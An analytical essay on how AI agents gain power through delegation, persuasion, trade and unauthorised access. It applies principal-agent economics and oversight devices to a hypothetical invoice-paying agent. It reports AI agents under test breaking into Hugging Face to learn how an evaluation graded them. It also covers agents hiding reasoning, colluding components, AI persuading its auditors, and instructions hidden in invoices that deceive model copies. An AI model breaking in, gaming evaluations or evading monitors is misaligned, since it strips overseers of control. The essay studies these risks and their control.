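Least privilege limits an assistant's usefulness more when it restricts reading than when it restricts acting. A proactive assistant needs broad access to information in advance, but it can ask for most permissions to act when it needs them. Broad read access is also dangerous because it supplies the private data and usually the untrusted content in Willison's trifecta. A user who lets an assistant read her whole inbox therefore has a strong reason to restrict whom it can write to.

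Isolating the agent is another partial safeguard. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, won't run such agents without measures such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer closed off from the real one) and strict firewall rules. Dots and Muse come with separate computers, so a faulty command there should not erase the files on the user's laptop. But every app the user connects gives the agent a way to act outside that computer, and an assistant is much less useful without connected apps.

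### Whether accepting a permission request is delegation

Suppose a Muse user taps "accept" on a request for access to her email, calendar and payment card. She has delegated authority by the plain definition, and the AI system has taken nothing she didn't give. To that extent, the claim that AI gains power only through delegation holds. But she has probably never thought about what the three permissions allow together.

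Nguyen Anh Tuan, who heads the Boston Global Forum, sets a higher standard in *Who May Command?* (2026). He holds that an AI agent is under human command only if someone knowingly granted its mandate, gave it specific bounds, observes it continuously and can revoke it at once. He also requires fresh authorisation for any change in its tools, data or degree of autonomy. Few consumers who accept a broad request would meet this standard. It is also hard to satisfy in practice. Nguyen warns that when people receive more requests than they can examine, "Approval becomes a click." Someone who must authorise every change to 30 connected apps will soon be clicking without reading.

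People often grant broad authority to other people, so breadth alone can't be the problem. An executive may give a personal assistant her diary, her keys and a company card without listing what the assistant may do. This works because both of them know roughly what is out of bounds, such as selling the executive's car, and because a person works slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake. An AI agent may infer many of the same unstated limits, but Yue's inbox shows that even a stated limit can fail, and too fast for the owner to cross the room and intervene.

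Accepting a broad permission request is best seen as real delegation of access, but only weak evidence that the user chose everything the agent can then do. Much of the choice belongs to the developer, who decides which permissions to bundle into one request and which settings are on by default. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes between agents that act as proxies, copying their user's attitude to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or tightly constrains. Permissions can be arranged in the same two ways, and a user who accepts the defaults is in effect using an off-the-shelf tool, even if it is advertised as a proxy.

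With one tap, a user can give an AI agent access to an inbox containing information about friends, relatives and colleagues who have neither consented nor delegated anything to the agent. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raises the concern that Muse will build up a memory of people who never signed up for it.

Sometimes a company grants authority without anyone tapping a button. According to OpenAI, dots have been available by default in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces since 18 November 2026, unless an administrator opts out. If the manufacturer has such a workspace and its administrator never looked at the setting, its staff may now create dots even though nobody at the company chose to allow it.

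## Whether an AI system can gain power nobody gave it

An AI system might gain power without anyone choosing to delegate it, by persuading people to act for it, earning money or trading for what it needs, or using access that nobody granted. When power is delegated, someone has made a choice, even if only by tapping "accept" on a broad permission request.

### Persuading people

Persuasion is an awkward case because an AI agent can influence the person who sets its limits. If the invoice agent talks the finance manager into raising its payment ceiling from $5,000 to $50,000, she has delegated the extra authority, so the agent technically still has only the power it was given. But the ceiling protects the manufacturer only if her judgement is independent of the agent. If the agent instead persuades a clerk at the bank to waive a required check, it gains power that the manufacturer never gave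 it.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that people are already close to the limit of how well this can be done.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

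The researchers recruited 56 expert debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

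| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage came largely from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The truth of the claims had little effect on how persuasive they were, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims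 were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

This evidence meets only some of the prediction's terms. The human persuaders were trained, but they worked alone rather than in teams. Giving money away is an action, unlike changing a rating. But giving part of a £1 windfall to a children's charity is hardly against the giver's interests in the way that sending her savings to a fraudster would be. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to earlier tests, in which participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

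*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the essay's predictions about persuasion and forecasting false or soon to be false. That verdict is premature for the exact wording of the persuasion prediction, since nobody in these experiments did anything harmful to themselves. But the reasoning behind the prediction looks much weaker, because AI systems could not have moved similar people so much further on the same proposals if human persuaders were already near the limit.

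The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about giving. An AI system that needed someone's lasting support would therefore have to keep persuading them, but the invoice agent needs the manager's agreement only once for a large payment to go out.

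Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arrangements:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, for eight weeks
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation

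Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have an openly persuasive conversation.

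The two chatbots differed in how much they could argue, as well as in secrecy. The covert one had to wait for users to raise the subject, while the open one had a whole conversation about it. So the experiment shows only that the amount of covert argument that fits into normal use had little effect, not that covert arguments are weak. It also measured opinions about a policy, so it didn't test the prediction about self-harming actions.

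Outside the laboratory, the main obstacle to AI persuasion seems to be getting people's attention. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 10,000 voters would lead to between 17 and 34 long conversations. Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did badly, but this is weaker evidence because election results have many causes and an advertisement, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a voter's objections.

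Unlike those voters, the finance manager has to read the invoice agent's messages as part of her job, and the agent can produce reasons for a payment far faster than she can check them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that AI systems might persuade the people auditing them. The manufacturer could limit each request to 50 words, but the AI system in the experiment was as persuasive as a coached champion debater even with such a limit and slower replies.

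In all these studies the researchers told the AI system what to argue. They measured how well it can persuade, not whether it would try to gain anything for itself. If a company or a political campaign gives the instructions, much of the resulting power belongs to that company or campaign.

### Earning and trading

An AI system could also gain power by acquiring things that are useful for many purposes, most obviously money. Bales points out that a wealthy AI system could direct human labour by employing people. It would not have to deceive anyone, and some of the employees might be better off.

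Suppose the manufacturer gives its invoice agent a budget of $1,000 for data and computing, and lets it add whatever it saves by negotiating discounts to that budget. If the budget grows by 10% a month, it reaches about $9,850 after two years. The company chose the rule, so in one sense it delegated the whole amount, but nobody decided that the agent should have almost ten times its original budget. The company can prevent this by taking back everything above $1,000 at the end of each month.

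Any trading partner can refuse to deal with an AI agent, as Amazon did when it moved to block Muse, so power gained through trade still depends on human choices. But most of the people making those choices are not the agent's principal, and each sees only one transaction. A seller of computing power, for example, has no particular reason to ask what else the customer has bought.

Bales argues that even AI systems with no concern for people might find trade more useful than force. People would probably retaliate against an attack, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with some systems against others. He compares this with relations between nations, which can often benefit from another's labour more cheaply by trading than by fighting. The analogy is only moderately reassuring because, as Bales acknowledges, countries also use trade to put pressure on each other.

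Whether people lose when an AI system gains resources depends on how it gets them. In Bales's example, a new mining technology can leave both its developer and everyone else with more material. But if the supply is limited, one buyer's gain leaves less for others. An AI agent that bought up scarce computing capacity could deprive people of it through honest purchases that broke no rule.

### Taking access without permission

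In 2026, AI agents under test entered outside computer systems without authorisation. So it is not literally true that AI systems gain power only through delegation. The agents' developers had given them the means to act, and some of the extra access may have come from combinations of permissions that nobody had examined. But the owners of the outside systems had delegated nothing, unless every weak defence counts as delegation.

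A weaker version of the claim still holds. Delegation determined where each of these AI agents started, because people had supplied its task, tools and computers. How far it could go from there also depended on its skill and on how well other people had protected their systems. The manufacturer can decide what to give its invoice agent, but not how carefully a supplier protects its own records.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed several of their views after the incidents. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a system. Their original argument placed the risks mainly in deployment, but banks, hospitals and other users have no chance to refuse an AI agent that causes damage during its developer's own tests.

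They also admit that they underplayed how uneven AI progress can be. A system may improve much faster at one kind of work than at others, and they underestimated how quickly this could happen in cybersecurity. They now think AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible.

They still consider the incidents primarily a security problem. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that further investment in control is likely to achieve more than the same investment in alignment. But they disagree with security specialists who think companies need only apply methods that have existed for 30 years. They consider controlling AI agents an unsolved problem, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough.

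According to Kapoor and Narayanan, much of the AI safety community instead sees a crisis of alignment. In this view, the break-ins matter because the AI agents were willing to do something their developers did not want. More capable agents may learn to hide their reasoning, which would make such behaviour harder to detect and correct. Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that "going rogue" is the wrong description, but they accept that the systems pose risks.

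The two readings are compatible. Precautions would have stopped these AI agents, but what they tried to do still matters. For a judgement about delegation, though, the lack of precautions is particularly troubling. If known methods would have worked, people could have limited what the agents were able to do, as Narayanan and Kapoor had always said. But the developers, who knew more about the systems than almost anyone, did not apply those limits. A manufacturer with a small IT department would probably not be more careful.

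Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the incidents support their view of AI as a gradual development. The AI agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted strongly. That is some evidence that warnings will come before disasters, but it is limited because an AI agent that hid its actions well would not appear among the known incidents.

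It is also possible that the AI agents did no serious harm mainly because they were not yet capable of it. If so, that protection will weaken as models improve, and the controls will have to prevent harm by more capable agents, which they have not yet been shown to do.

### Whether access becomes lasting power

An AI agent that breaks into a computer system gains some power, but may not keep it for long. Suppose the invoice agent finds the bank password and uses it to send three payments. If the company notices five hours later and changes the password, the agent can make no more transfers, although the company may never recover the money. To gain lasting power, the agent would have to keep its access after people discovered the break-in, or use that access to get something they could not take back. It would also need to keep running, which is difficult if its developer owns the computers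 it runs on and can shut it down.

Bales treats how AI systems gain power and whether people lose it as separate questions. One party can gain the ability to do things without others losing anything, and they may even benefit, but if it gains illegitimate power over them, they are disempowered by definition. Unauthorised access can give an AI agent either kind of power, or both. If the agent only reads a supplier's price list, it gains information and the supplier can still do everything it could before, though its secrets are no longer safe. If the agent changes the supplier's bank details, the supplier can no longer collect what it is owed.

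Even many such intrusions would not be enough to cause a large loss of human power. Bales describes a middle range of capability in which AI systems would have reason to control people. Less capable systems could not control them, while far more capable ones might have little use for human labour and face little threat from human resistance. He doesn't assume this range exists, and he warns that very capable systems could still harm people by changing the world around them.

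An AI system's goals also matter a great deal. In Bales's account, a system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale, has a reason to keep gathering resources and to remove even minor human interference. A system that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little reason to control anything afterwards.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the limited goal of finding out how an evaluation was grading them. They had little reason to keep their access once they had an answer, but the goal was enough to make them break in. Bales allows that if seizing control were easy enough, it could be a good strategy even for a system with a modest goal. A narrow task therefore protects the manufacturer less than it might expect if the AI agent can easily get into the systems around it.

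## Setting limits on delegated authority

If a narrow task does not limit an AI agent enough, the company using it has to set the limits. Companies have long done this with employees, whom they cannot fully monitor or trust, and economists have a theory of the problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. The agent has interests of his own, so he will not always do what is best for the principal.

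The principal can pay for monitoring, which Jensen and Meckling define broadly enough to include budget restrictions and operating rules. The agent can pay for bonding, meaning guarantees that he will not harm the principal or will compensate her if he does. The agent's decisions usually still diverge somewhat from the principal's interests, and the cost to her is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of all three. Suppose that each month a manufacturer spends $4,000 checking a bookkeeper's work, the bookkeeper pays $200 for insurance against his own dishonesty, and his remaining mistakes cost $1,500. The agency costs are $5,700. If another $3,000 of checking would prevent only $1,000 of mistakes, the company should accept the mistakes.

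### Hidden actions and hidden information

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmstrom traced the difficulty to what the principal can observe. She sees only a result, which depends partly on the agent's action and partly on luck. One example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. The machine may break down soon after careful work or run for months after careless work. If the owner pays him a flat wage, he gains nothing by working carefully. If she pays him by running time, he bears the risk of bad luck, and she has to compensate him for that. With Holmstrom's numbers, the best contract based on running time gets half the effort that would be best if she could watch him.

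Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) warns against taking "effort" literally, because the model fits many situations. For a bookkeeper, the hidden action might be whether he opened the delivery record before approving a bill.

A film of the bookkeeper at his desk would not reveal hidden information, such as whether he knows that a supplier's new price is far above the market rate. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) studies this problem in legislatures that delegate to civil servants. It argues that a legislature can keep all its powers to reward and punish and still have abdicated, if it can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones. The legislature can inspect the work itself, but that uses up the time that delegation was supposed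 to save. It can also ask the civil servants, who may withhold what they know, or an informed outsider, who may have reasons to mislead it.

### When a manager can overrule but lacks the information to do so

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from a model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). A principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would choose one without knowing more. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth *b* to him. She receives α*B* on average if his favourite goes ahead, and he receives β*b* on average if hers does. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how well each party's favourite suits the other.

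Both of them investigate. She learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. He does so with probability *e*. If she keeps the formal right to decide, there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability *E*, she is informed and picks her favourite.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only he is informed. He recommends his favourite and she approves it, because α*B* is better than nothing.
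- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

The agent therefore has real authority in (1 − *E*)*e* of decisions. If investigating costs her *g*ₚ(*E*) and costs him *g*ₐ(*e*), their payoffs are:

> principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*)
>
> agent: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

The table compares an attentive principal with an overloaded one whose agent is very well informed.

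| | Attentive principal | Overloaded principal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is informed (*E*) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the agent is informed (*e*) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| She decides | 60% | 10% |
| The agent has real authority | 28% | about 86% |
| No project | 12% | about 4% |

Her formal right is the same in both columns. Whether having less real authority leaves her worse off depends on α. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the attentive principal receives (0.6 + 0.28α)*B* and the overloaded one receives (0.1 + 0.855α)*B*, so the overloaded principal does better if α is above roughly 0.87. A manager can therefore benefit from losing most of her real authority if her subordinate wants nearly the same things as she does.

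The model also gives a value for the formal right itself. If the principal gave it up, an informed agent would always choose his own favourite project, and he would follow her preference only when he was uninformed. Her payoff would be *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*ₚ(*E*). With both parties' efforts held fixed, that is *Ee*(1 − α)*B* less than if she kept the right. The right to overrule matters only when both are informed and they disagree. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they prefer the same project. If α is 0.9, the attentive principal overrules her agent in 4.2% of decisions and the overloaded one in just under 1%. With 10,000 invoices a month, the attentive principal would overrule 420 payments and the overloaded one 95.

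The principal and the agent each adjust their effort to the other's. The agent investigates until his marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*, so he tries less hard when she is more likely to overrule him. The principal investigates until hers equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, so she checks less when he is well informed and shares her aims. Giving him the formal right to decide encourages his initiative but reduces her control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because subordinates try harder when they know their manager has too many of them to interfere much.

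In their model, the principal should delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the agent, and those on which she can trust him. Aghion and Tirole think real companies behave roughly like this. Head offices often leave purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions but keep control of advertising and union bargaining, where one division's choice can hurt the others. A high average α is not enough, though, because the agent might still be able to impose something terrible in rare circumstances. If the invoice agent pays 9,900 of 10,000 bills correctly, the company has good evidence of how it handles ordinary bills but very little of how it would handle a forged request to change a bank account.

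Urgency also moves real authority to the agent, because the principal spends less time checking a decision that will soon lose its value. An agent might therefore delay a proposal the principal would dislike, and Aghion and Tirole suggest that lateness could itself be a warning. By that reasoning, the finance manager should check most carefully the payments that enter her queue ten minutes before the bank's cut-off.

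An uninformed principal can still refuse to approve any project unless the agent supplies evidence that rules out the worst ones. For example, a manager could release a payment only if it comes with a delivery record from the warehouse's own system, which the AI agent handling invoices can't edit. She wouldn't know whether the price was fair, but the company wouldn't pay for goods that never arrived.

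### Inspections and complaints

A principal can look for trouble or wait for someone to report it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods police patrols and fire alarms. With police patrols, a legislature inspects an agency's work itself. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and responds when they do. The complainants do most of the work of finding problems, and officials who expect complaints may behave better.

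Fire-alarm oversight relies on people to report problems, so it works only as well as their reporting. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes research by Prendergast on officials who hand out benefits. Clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit, but not when he grants one they shouldn't have had. Other research, on courts, found that people who raise the alarm too often may be ignored.

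The manufacturer's suppliers have the same bias. They will report an underpayment, but many will keep quiet about an overpayment. If half of the invoice agent's 100 monthly errors are overpayments, a company that relies on complaints may find only the other 50 and believe it has found every error. A patrol that checks 200 invoices at random would catch only one of the overpayments on average. The company would catch more by comparing every payment with the price on the purchase order, which a simple program can do overnight.

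A report is not reliable just because somebody asked for it. Lupia and McCubbins point out that anyone who communicates has an opportunity to lie, so a principal who wants to learn from others has to understand their motives and, if possible, change them. They think Congress has the means to do this. How a company would do it with an AI agent is less obvious, because the agent's motives, if it has any, are harder to establish than a supplier's.

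### Devices that organisations already use

Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations as different as partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all control agency problems by separating the people who initiate and carry out decisions from the people who ratify and monitor them. Most of the controls in an ordinary accounts department apply that principle or limit someone's authority by amount or date.

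| Device | Applied to the invoice agent | Weakness if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Signing limit | It pays bills up to $500 and queues the rest for the manager | One payment of $5,000 can become ten of $500 |
| Budget | The bank stops its payments at $50,000 a day | It can lose the same amount again the next day |
| Separation of duties | It pays suppliers, but only a clerk can add or change them | The clerk may enter whatever the AI agent sends her |
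| Two-person approval | Two managers release any payment above $20,000 | Each may assume that the other has checked |
| Expiry date | Its bank login lapses every month | Renewal can become a habit |
| Audit | An accountant compares payments with deliveries | The money has already gone |

The weaknesses differ, so the devices work better together. The daily budget, for instance, limits what the invoice agent can achieve by splitting payments.

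Suppose the company would discover a run of wrong payments and cut off the invoice agent's access within three days. With a cap of $50,000 a day, it can lose at most $150,000 in payments, even if all of them go to a thief. This limit does not depend on the model's capability or error rate. The cap is rather low for 10,000 invoices a month, since it allows an average of about $100 for each of some 500 bills a working day, so the agent could make only the small payments on its own. Halving the time to detection would reduce the possible loss as much as halving the cap, and would block fewer legitimate payments.

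The $150,000 limit holds only if the invoice agent cannot create suppliers. A clerk who compares the company's payments with its suppliers' own statements could find a diverted payment within three days, because the real supplier would still be asking for its money. The same check would miss payments to an invented supplier, whose statements would match them. If nobody noticed until an audit 60 banking days later, the same cap would permit a loss of $3 million. If the company had set the cap for each supplier separately, every new supplier would raise the total possible loss.

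Many companies will prefer to check an AI agent's payments after it makes them rather than before. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse the decision at a cost. The principal will do so only when the error costs more than the reversal. If recovering a wrong transfer takes $400 of staff time, the company will rationally let a $300 mistake stand, and a fraudster who knows the recovery cost can keep each theft below it. When a company should require approval beforehand depends on what that approval costs.

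### Incentives without an employee

Much of principal-agent theory is about how to motivate people, and this part does not apply well to AI agents. In the standard theory, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe it, pay shares out risk and rewards productive work. The invoice agent has no income to put at risk and no use for a bonus, and it does not fear dismissal the way a bookkeeper who depends on a salary does.

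Reputation is an imperfect incentive even for people. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, Holmström showed that concern for one's career fully solves the incentive problem only under narrow conditions, such as when outsiders can observe everything inside the firm. An AI agent has no career. Its developer has a reputation and revenue to protect, but these motivate the developer rather than the agent, and the developer never sees the manufacturer's invoices.

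As counterevidence, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall in *AI & Humans* that early users of ChatGPT seemed to get better answers when they promised it a cash tip or threatened to punish it. Nobody paid the tips, so ChatGPT seems to have been responding to the wording of the request, and a company could hardly rely on this effect to control payments. Schneier and Sanders make a stronger case about instructions. They find that Anthropic's advice on running teams of AI agents resembles a manual on delegation: state a clear objective, specify the output, explain which tools to use, and set boundaries.

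Aghion and Tirole's model has different implications when the agent has no motives. In the model, a principal gives up formal authority mainly to encourage the agent's initiative and to make the job attractive enough for him to take. An AI agent needs no persuading to take the job, and it presumably reads a delivery record just as thoroughly after a manager has overruled it a thousand times, unless its training or instructions make it behave otherwise. The manufacturer therefore gains little by giving up the right to overrule, and the argument for deliberate overload no longer applies. But the manager's time is as scarce as before, and an AI agent produces proposals faster than any bookkeeper, so the company will probably keep every formal right while *E* falls towards zero.

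### Logs, permissions and copies

One advantage AI agents have over employees is that a company can record everything they do through its software, including each file opened, each query and each payment. Much of what Holmstrom treated as hidden action is then visible. The log has to be kept where the AI agent can't alter it, and it won't cover anything done outside the recorded systems. Within those limits, it's far more complete than any record of a bookkeeper's day.

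Somebody still has to use the log. If the invoice agent takes 20 steps for each of 10,000 invoices a month, it generates 200,000 entries, and Lupia and McCubbins's objection to direct monitoring applies to anyone who tries to read them all. Programs can search for known signs of trouble, such as a payment without a matching delivery. They help less with hidden information, because a log can show that the agent opened a supplier's price list without showing what the model inferred from it. Holmstrom's result on the value of information also assumes that the principal can use what she learns to adjust the agent's pay. The manufacturer has to use it to correct instructions, change permissions or replace the model instead.

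The other advantage is enforcement. A bookkeeper with a $500 signing limit can sign for $5,000 and face the consequences later, but the invoice agent can't exceed a limit set in the bank's software unless it finds a way around it. Such limits apply the principle of least privilege to amounts and dates.

However, copies of a model share its faults. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the reviewers are copies of the same model with the same instructions and documents, they may miss the same payments, and the combined rate could stay close to 10%. An instruction hidden in an invoice that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other. Giving the copies separate logins is therefore not enough to separate duties. The second check should come from a different model, a person, or, best of all, a simple program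 that compares numbers and can't read the supplier's prose.

The employment analogy also leaves out the developer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships between people and AI systems "layered" because the provider shapes them from outside. When a developer replaces the model in an update, the manufacturer's months of experience with the old version become weaker evidence about α. A company that raises an AI agent's signing limit as its track record grows should lower the limit again when the model changes.

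*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether such limits give people control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't require direct command over an AI system. It gives four conditions: people can set and change goals, they have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, they have enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and the parts of the system have sufficiently compatible goals. For example, a monthly audit of payments that settle in seconds doesn't meet the second condition, however thorough it is, because it comes too late to stop a payment.

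Chin and colleagues add that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. This makes the 86% figure less alarming than it looks. The overloaded manager no longer controls individual payments, but she may still control the budget, the list of suppliers and the renewal of the login. She loses control at that level too if she bases her budget decisions on summaries that the invoice agent wrote.

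### Drexler's institutions of AI systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would extend this approach to AI systems of any capability. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he argues that intelligence is a resource that people can organise, and need not take the form of a single AI system pursuing its own agenda. Human institutions already build spacecraft without anyone who understands the whole project. Drexler proposes to divide AI work into similar roles:

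- Planning: several competing models propose plans and criticise each other's.
- Choosing: people decide, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.
- Execution: specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with defined authority and resources.
- Assessment: other systems monitor the results, and people revise the plans.

At the manufacturer, one model might propose payments and another developer's model might look for reasons to reject them. The manager would set the rules and decide disputed cases, an ordinary program would make the transfers, and a separate system would reconcile the accounts.

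Like Bales, Drexler accepts that a system with unbounded goals would tend to keep gathering resources, but he thinks designers can avoid building one by giving each system a task with a deadline and a budget. He argues that people can trust the overall structure without any single component having to be reliable, and that AI systems can be as capable as the ones they check. If he is right, people don't have to choose between limiting capability and relying on alignment.

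The components might collude. Drexler replies that collusion requires a shared improper goal, and that adversarial roles, diverse training and restricted communication all make such a goal less likely. This is plausible for a well-designed system, but these safeguards also have to work in the system a company actually builds. The hundreds of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face don't test his design, because they shared a goal and had no assigned critics, but they do show that many agents can end up pursuing the same improper end without anyone intending it. Diversity may also be expensive, and if a company buys all its components from one developer, they will be less diverse than they appear in the system's design.

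Even without collusion, the person who chooses may have little real authority. She sees plans and criticisms written by AI systems, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms her *E* depends largely on those systems. Competing advisers can help. Cameron and Gordon find that an electoral challenger, who gains by exposing an incumbent's failures, can be a very informative source for voters, provided they can verify the challenger's claims with almost no effort. A finance manager can easily check a critic's claim that a delivery record is missing, but not a claim that a ten-year supply contract is unwise. If two models disagree about the contract, she may simply approve the plan with the more convincing defence.

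## Deciding when a person must review the work

Under human review, a person checks an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. The manufacturer pays for this check on every invoice, but gains from it only when the payment is wrong and the reviewer notices. Whether review is worth the money depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a payment is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches
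- *L*, what the company loses on a wrong payment, after recovering what it can
- *c*, the cost of one review

Without review, the company expects to lose *pL* on each invoice. With review, it pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because some errors get past the reviewer. Review is the cheaper arrangement when

> *pdL* > *c*

so it stops paying once the error rate falls below a threshold of *c*/(*dL*).

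Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to review a payment, which costs the company $2. She catches 80% of wrong payments, and each wrong payment that goes out costs the company $500. The threshold above which review saves money is then 0.5%, or one wrong payment in 200. If the invoice agent gets 1% of its 10,000 monthly payments wrong, reviewing all of them costs $20,000 and prevents 80 errors, which saves $40,000. If a better model gets only 0.2% wrong, review still costs $20,000 but prevents 16 errors, which saves $8,000. The company will then drop the review, even if everyone there is careful.

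The threshold falls as the possible loss rises.

| Loss per wrong payment | Review stops paying below an error rate of |
|---|---|
| $50 | 5% |
| $500 | 0.5% |
| $5,000 | 0.05% |
| $50,000 | 0.005%, or one payment in 20,000 |

As AI systems improve, then, human review should continue longest where an error costs most. The company can also use the rule to decide which invoices are large enough to review. At an error rate of 1%, review is worth its cost for any invoice on which an error would cost more than $250. At 0.2%, that threshold rises to $1,250.

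The formula leaves out the cost of delaying good payments. If the clerk wrongly stops 1% of them and each delay costs $50, that adds about 50 cents to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from 0.5% to about 0.63%. The formula also uses only averages, so a one-in-20,000 chance of losing $50,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $2.50. This is reasonable only for a company that can survive losing $50,000.

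### Missed errors and other people's losses

A reviewer will probably not keep catching 80% of errors as they become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the clerk reviews a wrong payment about once every five hours, but at 0.2% she reviews one only about every three working days. Someone who has just approved hundreds of correct payments probably checks the next one less carefully. If she catches only 40% of errors at the lower rate, a month of review saves $4,000 instead of $8,000. Experiments on deference, in which people adopt an AI system's recommendation in place of their own judgement, could measure how far attention falls.

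How the work looks may matter as well as how often it contains errors. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study which found that code written by AI agents contained more redundancy per change than code written by people, and left more work for later. But reviewers felt better about approving the agents' code.

Rare errors cause the most trouble where the stakes are highest. In theory, reviewing payments that could lose $50,000 is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.005%. But at that rate, a clerk who reviewed every invoice would see only one wrong payment every two months. If she caught only 10% of such errors, review would be worthwhile only down to an error rate of 0.04%, eight times as high. The company can't learn her true catch rate from ordinary work, because ten errors would take 20 months to appear. It could instead slip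 ten false invoices into each month's batch and count how many she stops, which would also give her more errors to find.

The other distortion is that a company counts only its own losses. Suppose the manufacturer bears half the cost of a wrong payment, and suppliers or customers bear the rest. Its own loss is $250 instead of $500, so it stops reviewing when the error rate falls below 1%, even though review is worthwhile for everyone together down to 0.5%. At 0.8%, review costs $20,000 a month and prevents $32,000 of losses, but only $16,000 of that would have fallen on the company. Dropping review therefore saves the company $4,000 a month and costs the others $16,000. The gap between the two thresholds depends on who has to pay for the harm, which is largely a matter of law.

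### Rubber stamps and their alternatives

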